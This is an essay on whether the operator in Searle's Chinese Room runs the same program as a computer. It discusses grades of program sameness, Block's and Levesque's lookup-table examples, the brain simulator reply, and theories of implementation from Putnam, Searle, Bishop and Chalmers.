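# Does the Chinese Room Run the Same Program as a Computer?

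## Searle's argument and where it needs the room to match the computer

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand a language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself in a locked room, answering questions in Chinese by following English instructions, while knowing no Chinese. He argued that a computer that answered the same questions would have nothing he lacked, and so wouldn't understand Chinese either. He concluded that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program, however good its answers.

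Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the Chinese Room for more than four decades, often over whether something in the room other than the man might understand Chinese. A prior question is whether the man runs the same program as the computer he stands in for. If he doesn't, his failure to understand Chinese has no bearing on computers. Searle spends very little of his article showing that the programs are the same. How closely they must match depends on what the argument uses the match for.

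### The scenario

Searle took his example from a story-understanding program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM, the "Script Applier Mechanism". It answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories left out. In one of Searle's illustrations, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader answers no, although the story never mentions eating. If the man is instead pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, the reader answers yes. Schank's machines could give the same answers because they stored a representation of what people generally know about restaurants.

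In the room, Searle receives three batches of Chinese writing. The second batch comes with rules in English for correlating its symbols with those of the first, and the third comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. The rules are "formal", meaning only that he can identify every symbol by its shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

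Searle then supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody reading his answers could tell them from a native speaker's. This goes beyond what Schank's programs could do. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that they could handle only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant. For contrast, Searle also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands the English ones. For the Chinese, he writes, he is "simply an instantiation of the computer program".

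Searle uses that phrase without defending it. "Instantiation" is his word for what others call implementation, and understanding his claim requires a clear idea of what a program is and what it takes to run one.

### Running a program by hand

A program is a finite set of instructions that determines what a machine does next, given its current state and input. One of the simplest examples goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 paper, and Jack Copeland explains it in his guide to the papers in Turing's *The Essential Turing* (2004). The program runs on a machine with an endless, initially blank tape divided into squares, which the machine scans one at a time. The machine is always in one of four states, which work like the positions of a dial and give it a small memory.

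| State | Scanned square | What to do | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move one square right | b |
| b | blank | move one square right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move one square right | d |
| d | blank | move one square right | a |

Starting in state a, the machine prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square, and so on forever. The table is the whole program. It doesn't specify what the machine is made of or what makes it follow the table. Copeland remarks that Turing had no need to propose a mechanism, though one might picture a bank of switches and plugs. Implementation is the relation between a physical thing and a table that it runs. A person with a strip of squared paper could also implement the table, without needing to know what the digits were for. He would keep the current letter on a slip, find its row, follow the instructions there and change the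 letter.

Turing used the term "paper machine" for a set of simple steps in a natural language that a human being carries out. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that he had made one that played chess. The person working it need not know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols are about chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a string such as "N–QB7" can mean nothing to them. Turing later worked through a set of chess-playing rules himself, taking more than half an hour a move, and lost a game to his colleague Alick Glennie. It would be odd to deny that a chess program ran just because a person carried out its steps.

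The paper machine is the precedent for Searle's room, and it makes his phrase about instantiation seem fairly unproblematic. But the chess case is easier because its instructions existed and one man could carry them out in an afternoon or so. Also, nobody based a claim about every possible program on them.

Searle does rest such a claim on his room, because of the view he is attacking. That view, which he calls strong AI, is that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands. He does not attack weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he restates strong AI as the thesis that any system, whether made of silicon chips, beer cans or toilet paper, must have thoughts and feelings if it implements the right program with the right inputs and outputs. Because of the word "must", someone who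 says only that some programmed computers might turn out to think is not defending strong AI, and Searle says he has no argument against that person. He also notes that he does not attribute strong AI to Schank himself.

### The argument in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. In slightly different words:

1. If strong AI is true, there is some program for conversing in Chinese, C, such that any system that runs C comes to understand Chinese by running it.
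2. I could run C without coming to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 says that strong AI implies that whatever runs C understands, and premise 2 supplies a counterexample, which has to be something that runs C and does not understand. A man asleep in the room understands no Chinese either, but he is not a counterexample because he isn't running anything.

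So premise 2 makes two claims. The first is that the man in the room, the operator, would not understand Chinese. Most readers have granted this, and those who resist the conclusion often do so through the systems reply, which holds that the understanding would belong to the whole room rather than to him. The second claim is that C would be running in the room. This is the matching premise, that the operator together with his instruction book, papers and stored symbols implements the same program as the computer the room stands for. Searle's story makes this premise easy to miss because he tells us that the rules *are* the program and that the operator follows them. Whether following such rules amounts to running a program is a separate question. In 1990 Searle listed, among common objections, the complaint that a conscious agent going through the steps is no longer implementing a program.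 He did not answer it individually, but said that all the objections he listed fail to address the difference between manipulating symbols and having mental contents, and went on to discuss the systems reply.

Searle also needs the matching premise to generalize from one man to all computers. In 1980 he wrote that "the computer has nothing more than I have", and in a 1999 summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave as his reason that no computer, "qua computer, has anything the man does not have". He seems to reason that if running C gave a machine an understanding of Chinese, it would have to do so through something the machine has because it runs C. The man has all of that too, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Hence no machine understands Chinese solely because it runs C, though the argument leaves open that a machine might understand it for some other reason.

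Searle's remark that the computer has nothing the man does not have is true only if the man carries out every one of the computer's steps. If he produced the right answers by a shortcut that skipped half of them, the computer would have something he does not, and a defender of strong AI could say that the understanding lay in the skipped steps.

### This program and any program

Who chooses C? Strong AI, as premise 1 has it, is the claim that there is at least one program that suffices. Written out, it has this shape:

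*There is a program P such that, for every system x, if x runs P, then x understands Chinese.*

To deny this is to assert:

*For every program P there is a system x such that x runs P and x does not understand Chinese.*

Searle has to show that, for every program, he could run it without understanding. If he showed this for only one program, a defender of strong AI could reply that a better program would understand. His argument therefore places two demands on the room. First, when the operator works through a given rule book, the room must really be running the program that the rule book expresses. Second, the room must be able to run any program that a defender of strong AI might propose, including ones that nobody has written. Turing's chess game bears on whether a man can run a given program by hand, but it does very little to show that he could run every program.

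Searle accepts the wider demand. He writes that his arguments don't depend on the details of Schank's programs and would also apply to SHRDLU and ELIZA, two earlier language programs, and to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". He says he can have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing, and that a human being can follow, without understanding, whatever formal principles are put into a computer. Near the end of the article he makes a slightly different claim, that for any program, *something* could run it without having mental states. The logic requires only this, since the x in the second formula need not be a man. It could be his water pipes, or the computer that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described, made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But a defender of strong AI will insist that the water pipes do understand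 if they run the right program. A human operator provides better evidence because he can report whether he understands. The thought experiment's persuasive force therefore depends on a person being able to run any program.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, argues that Searle needs an extra premise to get from "this operator lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker" to "manipulating symbols is never enough for such states". He describes a possible world in which meaning emerges from symbol systems once they are rich enough. The operator there understands no Chinese with his present rules, but would if the rules were richer. This objection is correct against someone who has considered only one rule book. Searle's best answer is to ask for the richer rules, follow them, and report that he still doesn't understand Chinese. Shaffer would have to say that in his world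 Searle would report understanding it, so the two would be disagreeing about premise 2 for the richer program. Searle's answer works only if he can run that program, though. People usually support this assumption with the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any step-by-step method can. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Mark Sprevak, who in 2007 objected to the idea that any system can run any program.

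### What has to match

The room differs from a computer in most ways. It is slow, it uses paper, and a person who speaks English carries out the program. These differences don't by themselves count against the matching premise, because strong AI holds that the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is enough for understanding, whatever material it runs on. The room therefore has to match the computer only in its program, inputs and outputs. Someone who objects that silicon is essential has given up strong AI and conceded what Searle wanted to show.

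Searle uses this point against several of his critics. Some would put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, and he replies that they have tacitly admitted that cognition is more than manipulating formal symbols. Others expect future machines to have whatever causal powers brains turn out to have, and he says they have replaced a definite thesis with the empty one that artificial intelligence is whatever artificially produces cognition. These replies seem fair if the critic is adding something to the program, but less fair if the critic is spelling out what running the program involves. For example, if a program by its nature has many parts working at once, a room that does one thing at a time may leave out some of the program, and running the program is what matters for strong AI.

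Some later discussions put the demand in terms of structure, whereas Searle's term in 1980 was "instantiation". One can ask whether the room and the computer are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one mapping between them preserves structure in both directions. Shaffer comes close to the structural wording when he describes the operator as "input-, output- and even transition state-equivalent" to a being with mental states. But he compares the operator with a native Chinese speaker, while Searle's argument needs the room to match a computer. Searle supposes only that the operator's answers resemble a native speaker's. He sees no reason to believe that he runs any program when he understands English, and presumably thinks the same of Chinese speakers and their Chinese.

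Even there, the argument may need less than isomorphism. Searle wrote in 2010 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that the notion "same implemented program" defines a class "specified independently of any specific physical realization". He calls it an equivalence class, a collection whose members all count as the same in one respect, as printed copies of a novel count as the same book. On this account, nobody has to match slips of paper with voltages, because the room and the computer belong to the same class if each passes a check against C.

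That makes the matching premise easier to satisfy, but it leaves open how to check for a match, and Searle's own remarks suggest different answers. In 1980 he said the operator was supposed to be following the computer's own principles, and he denied that his point was that machines can give the same outputs for the same inputs while working on "different formal principles". In 1990 he replied to the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who had put their hopes in brain-like networks of many units working in parallel. He argued that a single man is "computationally equivalent" to such a network because a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel one can. But two machines can compute the same function by quite different steps.

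## Choosing whether answers, algorithm or fine structure must match

Anyone who claims that the room and the computer run the same program has to say how closely the two must match. Philosophers have defended standards that range from matching only the answers to matching the organization of a brain's neurons.

### Four grades of sameness

Multiplying by four shows how the first three grades differ. One clerk receives the number 27, doubles it to 54 and doubles that to 108. A second clerk adds four 27s, getting 54 and then 81 before reaching 108. A third knows no arithmetic and writes 108 on every slip he receives. If the clerks only ever receive 27, all three give the same answers. The first two would also agree on any other number, so they compute the same function, meaning that they pair every possible input with the same output. But they follow different algorithms, because their steps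 and intermediate results differ.

Conversation works the same way, except that the input must include everything said so far, since the right reply to "Why?" depends on it. The fourth grade is stricter still and compares detail below the level at which programmers usually write. For every neuron-sized unit in one system, the other must have a unit that responds to its neighbors in the same way.

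| What must agree | What that involves | Who would call it enough for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Replies to the questions people actually ask | Someone who defines intelligence as passing a test |
| Function | Replies to every question anyone could ask | A behaviorist |
| Algorithm | The steps and internal states that lead to the replies | A functionalist who takes the mind to be a program |
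| Fine organization | The causal links among neuron-sized units | A microfunctionalist |

Behaviorists hold that having a mind consists in how one behaves and would behave. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, whatever material plays that role. Computational functionalists take these roles to be steps in processing information, so for them the algorithm is decisive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andy Clark argues in his book *Microcognition* for a version of functionalism called microfunctionalism, in which the roles belong to much smaller units, such as those of a neural network.

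Searle's argument requires the operator to follow the same algorithm as the computer, since he has to carry out every step the computer does. But readers of Searle's story learn a lot about how convincing the answers are and very little about the steps that produce them, so they can easily settle for matching answers without noticing.

### A table of every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything anyone says to it but has no intelligence at all. Most people would take this capacity as excellent evidence of intelligence. Block uses the machine to argue against some behaviorists, who go further and say that intelligence is simply the capacity itself.

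Block's machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of different strings of sentences that can be typed in that time is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large and clever team that picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them all on tape. The team might give that party a definite personality, such as that of an Aunt Bertha, to make the replies convincing. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

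Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and recorded it for exactly that conversation. He thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. But this machine is more like a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

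In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows this. Even if he is right, matching answers are not enough for Searle's purposes, because strong AI is a claim about programs.

Block also argues that something can be intelligent without thinking as humans do. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but process information differently. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language with simpler rules of inference. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because of this difference. Several different programs might therefore each be enough for understanding, but the room still has to run the particular program that a defender of strong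 AI has proposed.

Block briefly mentions a person who knows only English and memorizes responses in Chinese. This person is close to Searle's operator, which suggests that Searle's book might be a printed copy of Block's tape. An operator with such a book would understand no Chinese, and only a behaviorist would expect anything else in the room to understand it. The example would count against behaviorism, but it would have no bearing on a computer that worked out its replies, because the room would not be running that computer's program.

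The book would be too large to print. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences twenty words long. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that his machine need only be logically possible, because behaviorism is a claim about the concept of intelligence.

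### Adding by rulebook

That seems a good reply to a claim about concepts. But in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque thinks that talk of what is possible "in principle" has distracted people from asking what Searle's book would have to be like. He replaces the Chinese Room with a Summation Room, in which a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to hand back the sum of each.

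With Levesque's Book A, the person adds twenty numbers just by looking up the sum. The book has ten billion (10¹⁰) chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty, where the person finds the sum. The book therefore needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ entries, or 10²⁰⁰. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, which would mean even more entries per atom. A partial table wouldn't help much either, because Levesque took 10²⁰ entries to be at the limit of what anyone could then build, and the chance that a random list of numbers would be among them is one in 10¹⁸⁰.

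Book B contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of any two digits, and a few procedures for adding columns and carrying. The person begins with the rightmost column and adds its twenty digits one at a time. If the total is 94, he writes down the 4 and starts the next column from 9. After ten columns he has the answer. Levesque describes this book as "more like a pamphlet" and easy to memorize, yet it works for all 10²⁰⁰ lists. With small changes it would also work for longer lists and longer numbers.

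Levesque holds that a person who follows Book A is not adding, but that a person who learns Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't recognize the digits. Levesque also counts Book C as addition, so his objection to Book A is not that it uses a large table. In Book C, the person has a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and he applies it repeatedly as he works down the list. Levesque sees this as addition with ten billion "digits" instead of the usual ten. He cares whether the person takes the problem apart, solves the pieces and combines the results in a way that extends to any list.

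Levesque then turns to Searle's claim that he could memorize the whole Chinese book and still understand nothing. He asks why anyone should believe in a book that lets a person fake unrestricted conversation if no usable book lets a person fake adding twenty numbers. He thinks memorizing a book good enough to produce the conversation would give a person the ability to speak Chinese.

Levesque is convincing about lookup tables. Unrestricted conversation has far more possible inputs than the Summation Room, so any book a person could use must contain methods for working out replies. His step from there to understanding is much weaker, and he admits that he can offer only a loose argument about the Chinese book. Knowing how to add may just be the ability to follow a suitable procedure, but knowing Chinese also includes knowing what the words are about. A person could master Book B without realizing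 that its marks stand for numbers, and Searle would say that he is in the same position with the Chinese word for hamburger. In 1980 Searle gave the adding machine as an example of something that understands nothing.

Levesque's books also leave open which algorithm a usable room follows. Books B and C both teach addition, but a person who adds digit by digit takes different steps from one who adds in blocks of ten digits. The difference is greater for multiplication. The method children learn in school takes on the order of n² operations for two n-digit numbers, while one from 1962 takes on the order of n to the power 1.6. If a computer used the 1962 method and a man in a room used the school method, both would multiply, but they would run different programs.

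### What is in Searle's book?

Searle's descriptions of the book don't settle the matter. At times it sounds like a phrase book, as when he writes that the Chinese-processing part of him knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But when he sets out the systems reply, he gives the operator scratch paper for calculations and "data banks" of Chinese symbols, which would be of little use with a phrase book. The book can't be the kind of manual Levesque describes, which tells its reader to translate each question into English, think of an answer and translate it back. A large enough manual of this kind would teach Chinese, but only because the reader already understands English, and the computer doesn't already understand any language.

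The philosopher Georges Rey complains that functionalists never had a conversation manual in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program Rey favors would perceive, reason deductively and inductively, and make decisions based on its goals and its representations of the world. It would handle Chinese by converting sentences to and from its own internal representations. Rey accuses Searle of treating functionalism as behaviorism and ignoring how a system arrives at its replies. This is a fair complaint about a room with a phrase book, which might give the same replies as Rey's system without sharing any of its steps.

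Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blame its computational strategy. On their view the brain transforms vectors, which are lists of numbers such as the activity levels of many neurons, into other vectors, rather than applying rules to strings of symbols. They therefore accept Searle's conclusion about the kind of program he attacked in 1980 and deny only that it carries over to networks organized like a brain.

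Robert Damper argues in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* that we should expect these disagreements because the thought experiment is badly specified. He says it is an example of the fallacy of "undersupposing", a term he takes from a book on thought experiments. The designer leaves out too many details, so readers fill them in differently and end up arguing about different cases. Damper says Searle has left out "everything". Searle doesn't say how the program works, how it stores knowledge of the world, or how it would answer a question such as "what was the question that I asked just before the last one?" An operator who only matched single questions with single answers could not answer that one, because he would need a record of the conversation.

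Damper allows that Searle could hand the job of specifying the program back to AI researchers, since they are the ones making the claim. But he points out that Schank's program, which Searle borrowed from them, could never have passed the Turing test, so it can't be the one in the room. So he thinks Searle must supply a better specification or admit that he can't. Damper was writing in the 2000s, when nobody knew how to build a program that could pass the test.

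Searle can meet all three complaints with his offer to run any formal program his critics like. The book can contain rules for the inferences and internal representations Rey wants, and the operator can do the Churchlands' vector calculations by multiplying and adding numbers. Searle even supposes, for the sake of argument, that Chinese speakers run Schank's program exactly. He says an English speaker could still run the same program without understanding Chinese.

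Searle can in principle leave the program unspecified. A proof about all triangles can start with a triangle whose angles are unspecified, and it is sound as long as it never relies on a feature that only some triangles have. Searle's proof, however, includes a judgment that the operator would understand nothing, and each reader makes this judgment while picturing a particular book. If a reader pictures a phrase book, the judgment may not apply to Rey's program. Damper's complaint therefore has some force as a warning about the evidence for premise 2, even though Searle can fairly ask his opponents to choose the program. The natural test is to let them choose the most demanding program they can think of.

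### Water pipes arranged like neurons

Critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed such a program to Searle before he published. It would simulate the actual sequence of neuron firings, synapse by synapse, in the brain of a native Chinese speaker answering questions about a story. They asked how the computer's program could differ from the brain's at the level of the synapses. Searle calls this the brain simulator reply.

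Searle first says that the brain simulator reply is an odd one for supporters of strong AI to make, since they had promised that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. This is a reasonable objection to Schank's admirers, but it has less force against Clark, who agrees that a computer running Schank's program understands nothing about restaurants. Clark thinks that rule-based programs of that type lack the "variable and flexible substructures" that matter in brains, and that a model with much smaller units could have them. He therefore sees the brain simulator as a better choice of program, not as something added to the program from outside.

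Searle then changes the room so that the man operates an elaborate set of water pipes and valves instead of shuffling symbols. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close. After all the right "firings", the answers come out at the far end of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

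The evidence for these two verdicts differs. The man can say whether he understands, as he could in the original room. But he now does little more than turn valves, and the structure that is supposed to matter is in the plumbing. Nobody can check from the pipes' point of view whether they understand. If someone asked them in Chinese, the answer would presumably be yes, because the speaker's brain would produce that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's verdict no longer rests simply on his own failure to understand, and that readers now rely on an intuition that waterworks don't understand anything.

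The encyclopedia traces this intuition to Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk into it as into a mill. A visitor would see only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. An equally enlarged brain would show only cells releasing chemicals, yet brains do understand Chinese, so the look of the machinery is poor evidence of whether it understands. The Churchlands make a similar point with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't be electromagnetic.

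Another case in the encyclopedia shows that the operator's ignorance proves little. A man named Otto loses one neuron to disease, and surgeons replace it with an artificial one that Searle operates by remote control, following a program. Searle doesn't know what Otto is thinking, but it would be absurd to infer that Otto has stopped understanding his own language. The disease then spreads, and Searle takes over more and more neurons while Otto's behavior stays the same. A follower of Searle would probably say that at some point Otto stops understanding. Perhaps he does, but Searle's ignorance can't show this, because it is the same at every stage.

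Searle has a better defense of his verdict on the pipes. He holds that brains produce understanding through their particular causal powers, and that a program has no causal powers of its own except to produce its next stage when something runs it. The pipes copy the pattern of the firings but leave out whatever else neurons do. He grants that other materials might also have the right powers, just as something without chlorophyll might be able to carry out photosynthesis. If the pipes turned out to understand Chinese, Searle could attribute this to some power of water in pipes, and say that the same program might run elsewhere without that power. But to show that it would then run without understanding, he needs a case where understanding is clearly absent, and the pipes are not such a case.

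Searle says the man could in principle internalize the structure of the pipes and do all the neuron firings in his imagination. The man could then report that he doesn't understand, although supporters of the systems reply would still dispute what his report shows. A microfunctionalist might object that the man no longer has the right fine organization. In the pipes, water from one junction physically affects the next, whereas the man remembers a number for each neuron and calculates the next number by rule. Block would have some sympathy with this objection. He describes a computer that predicts a philosopher's behavior by calculating the path of every particle in her body, and he judges that it is only working out trajectories, not doing philosophy.

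But this objection is risky for a defender of strong AI, because an ordinary digital computer running the brain simulation would also store a number for each neuron and calculate the next number by rule. If that disqualifies the man, it also disqualifies the computer, and running the program is no longer enough for understanding. If the computer's stored numbers do count as units with the right organization, the defender needs a reason why the man's remembered numbers don't. Whether there is such a reason depends on what it takes for a number in memory or a mark on paper to correspond to a state of the program.

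## Writing the mapping and testing whether it is genuine

A voltage in a memory chip and a mark on paper have almost nothing in common physically. They can correspond to the same state of a program only under a mapping, a rule that assigns a physical system's states, inputs and outputs to the program's. Anyone can write such a rule, but it is harder to say which rules show that a system really runs the program. It helps to start with a program small enough to check completely.

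### A counter in a circuit and on a desk

A program here has a set of states, a set of inputs and a transition rule, usually written δ (delta), that gives the next state for each state and input. For example, a counter might have three states, 0, 1 and 2, and two inputs, squiggle and squoggle, named after Searle's nonsense words for Chinese characters. A squiggle adds one modulo three, which means it takes the counter from 2 back to 0. A squoggle returns the counter to 0 from any state. Thus δ(1, squiggle) = 2 and δ(1, squoggle) = 0. With three states and two inputs, six transitions define the whole program.

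An engineer could build the counter from two buttons and two memory cells, each of which settles at a low or high voltage. The mapping f sends low-low to 0, low-high to 1 and high-low to 2. It sends a press of the left button to a squiggle and a press of the right button to a squoggle.

The operator could do the same job with three cards showing a circle, a square and a triangle. One card lies face up on his desk. When a slip with a squiggle arrives, his instructions are to replace the circle with the square, the square with the triangle, or the triangle with the circle. When a squoggle arrives, he puts out the circle. Here f maps the circle to 0, the square to 1 and the triangle to 2.

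| State and input | Next state | The two cells | The card on the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, squiggle | 1 | low-low to low-high | circle to square |
| 1, squiggle | 2 | low-high to high-low | square to triangle |
| 2, squiggle | 0 | high-low to low-low | triangle to circle |
| 0, squoggle | 0 | low-low stays | circle stays |
| 1, squoggle | 0 | low-high to low-low | square to circle |
| 2, squoggle | 0 | high-low to low-low | triangle to circle |

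To state the condition generally, let p be a physical state, i a physical input, and next(p, i) the physical state that follows. Then f must satisfy

*f(next(p, i)) = δ(f(p), f(i))*

for every state it covers and every input. On the left, the physical system changes and we translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then apply the program's rule. Both routes have to end in the same place. If the square is out and a squiggle arrives, the operator puts out the triangle, which translates as 2. If we translate first, we get state 1 and a squiggle, and δ gives 2 again. The table shows that the routes agree in all six cases, for the circuit and for the operator. A program that also produces outputs needs a similar condition for them.

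In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, presents essentially this condition as the standard definition of implementation, then argues against what people infer from it. Lerchner denies that any physical process is a computation in its own right.

### Why the match need not be one-to-one

The operator's circle card counts as 0 whether it lies on the left or right of the desk, even if it is upside down or stained. Similarly, a cell counts as low at both 0.1 and 0.2 volts. A mapping that preserves the transitions but may send many physical states to one program state is a homomorphism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes this many-to-one pattern at two levels, with many physical states for each algorithm state and many algorithms for each function.

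An isomorphism would be one-to-one, so it would allow the desk only three arrangements. Every crease in a card would then be a new state that the counter lacks. This standard is too strict, because no room would run the counter, and neither would any circuit, since voltages always vary a little. Even two laptops of the same model would fail to meet it.

The room and the circuit don't have to be isomorphic to each other either, since each needs only its own homomorphism to the counter. If we group the arrangements by whether the circle, the square or the triangle is showing, we again get a one-to-one match, this time between the three groups and the three states.

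But not every grouping works. Suppose that, when the circle was out, the operator answered a squiggle with the square on weekdays and the triangle on Sundays. We then couldn't predict the next shape from the circle and the squiggle alone, so f would fail. One requirement in Kanai and Ma's (2026) *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* is that the present group and the input together determine the next group.

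One program step may also take the operator many movements. He reads the slip, looks up the instruction, picks up one card and lays down another. No card is showing for a moment, so f assigns no state. This is fine if next(p, i) means the arrangement when he has finished with the slip, and if everyone agrees beforehand when to look, such as when he rings a bell. If someone could choose the moments afterwards, they could skip the operator's mistakes. Circuits also need agreed times for reading their state, since their voltages pass through intermediate values while they switch.

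### Making a wall count

The molecules of a brick wall never stop moving, so at five moments a minute apart the wall has five different arrangements, which we can label w₀ to w₄. Between these moments someone reads out the symbols squiggle, squiggle, squoggle, squiggle. Given these symbols, a counter that started from 0 would pass through the states 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. We can define f to map w₀ to 0, w₁ to 1, w₂ to 2, w₃ to 0 and w₄ to 1. The condition then holds at every step of the run.

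This run uses only three of the six transitions: a squiggle from 0 (twice), a squiggle from 1 and a squoggle from 2. It doesn't show whether the mapping holds for the other three. If the second symbol had been a squoggle, the counter would have gone from 1 to 0, but the wall would presumably still have gone into w₂, which f maps to 2. Perhaps the different sound would have moved a few molecules into some other arrangement, but f, as written, assigns that arrangement no state. We could extend f to cover it only by working out for ourselves what the counter should have done, whereas with the cards we fixed f before any slip arrived.

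In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam turned a trick of this kind into a theorem that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a program with finitely many states, and an open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach. Putnam argues that these influences keep a rock from ever being in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B over seven minutes. If we label the rock's condition in each minute s₁ to s₇, we can define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Under these definitions, the rock also alternates between A and B, and the laws of physics carry it from each condition to the next. The same procedure works for any sequence of states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025)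 traces an earlier version of the argument to Ian Hinckfuss.

Putnam's theorem applies to automata without inputs or outputs. A rock doesn't answer questions, so it can't implement a program for conversation in this way. But if something does give the right answers, Putnam's method lets us assign it any inner states we like. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes his conclusion that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviourism", and notes that Putnam had done more than anyone to establish computational functionalism in the 1960s and 1970s. If Putnam is right, anything that matches a program's answers also counts as matching its algorithm.

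Searle made a looser claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its molecular movements was isomorphic to the program's formal structure. He thought a large enough wall would run any program, including any program attributed to the brain. He wanted to show that whether an object is running a program is not a physical fact about it.

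Searle overstates the match when he calls it "isomorphic". WordStar's structure includes how it would respond to any key at any time. At most, the wall's movements match a record of one session, such as someone typing a letter. If the typist had pressed "delete", nothing in the wall would have removed a character.

J. Mark Bishop uses Putnam's construction to argue that computation doesn't produce consciousness. Suppose a robot is conscious for some period because of the program it runs. Once the period is over, the robot's inputs are fixed, and its program has gone through a single series of states. Under a suitable mapping, rocks and clouds went through the same series, so they would have been conscious too. Bishop calls the argument "Dancing with Pixies" because it would put little minds everywhere. He considers that conclusion absurd, and so rejects the claim that the program made the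 robot conscious.

### What would have happened

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He argues that a mapping shows implementation only if the physical states reliably cause one another in the way the program requires. The system must also meet the counterfactual condition, which requires that it would have made the right transitions for all the inputs and states that didn't occur in a given run. Putnam's rock meets neither requirement. If a truck had driven past in the third minute, the rock might have gone into a condition that isn't on Putnam's list. The circuit and the operator meet both, because pressing the other button or handing in the other slip would have led to the right result.

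Block and Rey defend strong AI's notion of a program on similar grounds, and Searle's wall is not much of a problem for either of them. In a 2002 essay, Block denies that whether something is a computer depends only on how we interpret it, and says Searle ignores the counterfactuals that must be true of whatever runs a program. Rey accepts Chalmers's reply to Putnam and accuses Searle of misunderstanding what it takes to realize a program.

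Other proposals also exclude the wall by how it responds to inputs. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (Zenil, 2013) treats programmability as the mark of a computer. Its test gives a system different starting conditions and uses a compression algorithm to measure how much the system's behavior changes. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) requires distinct inputs to produce outputs that aren't predictable from one another, and gives a wall a score of roughly zero. These tests help separate computers from walls, but they don't identify which program a computer is running, and Searle's argument depends on which program it is.

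The operator's cards can illustrate Bishop's answer to the counterfactual condition. If the six transitions are written on six pages of an instruction book, the operator consults only three of those pages in the run above. He would make the same movements in the same order if the other three were torn out before he started. If running the full program would have given something a mental state during those four minutes, it is hard to see how removing pages he would never have opened could take it away.

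This doesn't work as an objection to Chalmers's definition of implementation. An operator with three pages is not running the counter, because he would have no instruction to follow if he received a squoggle in state 1. He is running a smaller program that happens to match the counter on this run. Similarly, a car with cut brake cables has no working brakes, even if nobody presses the pedal during the journey.

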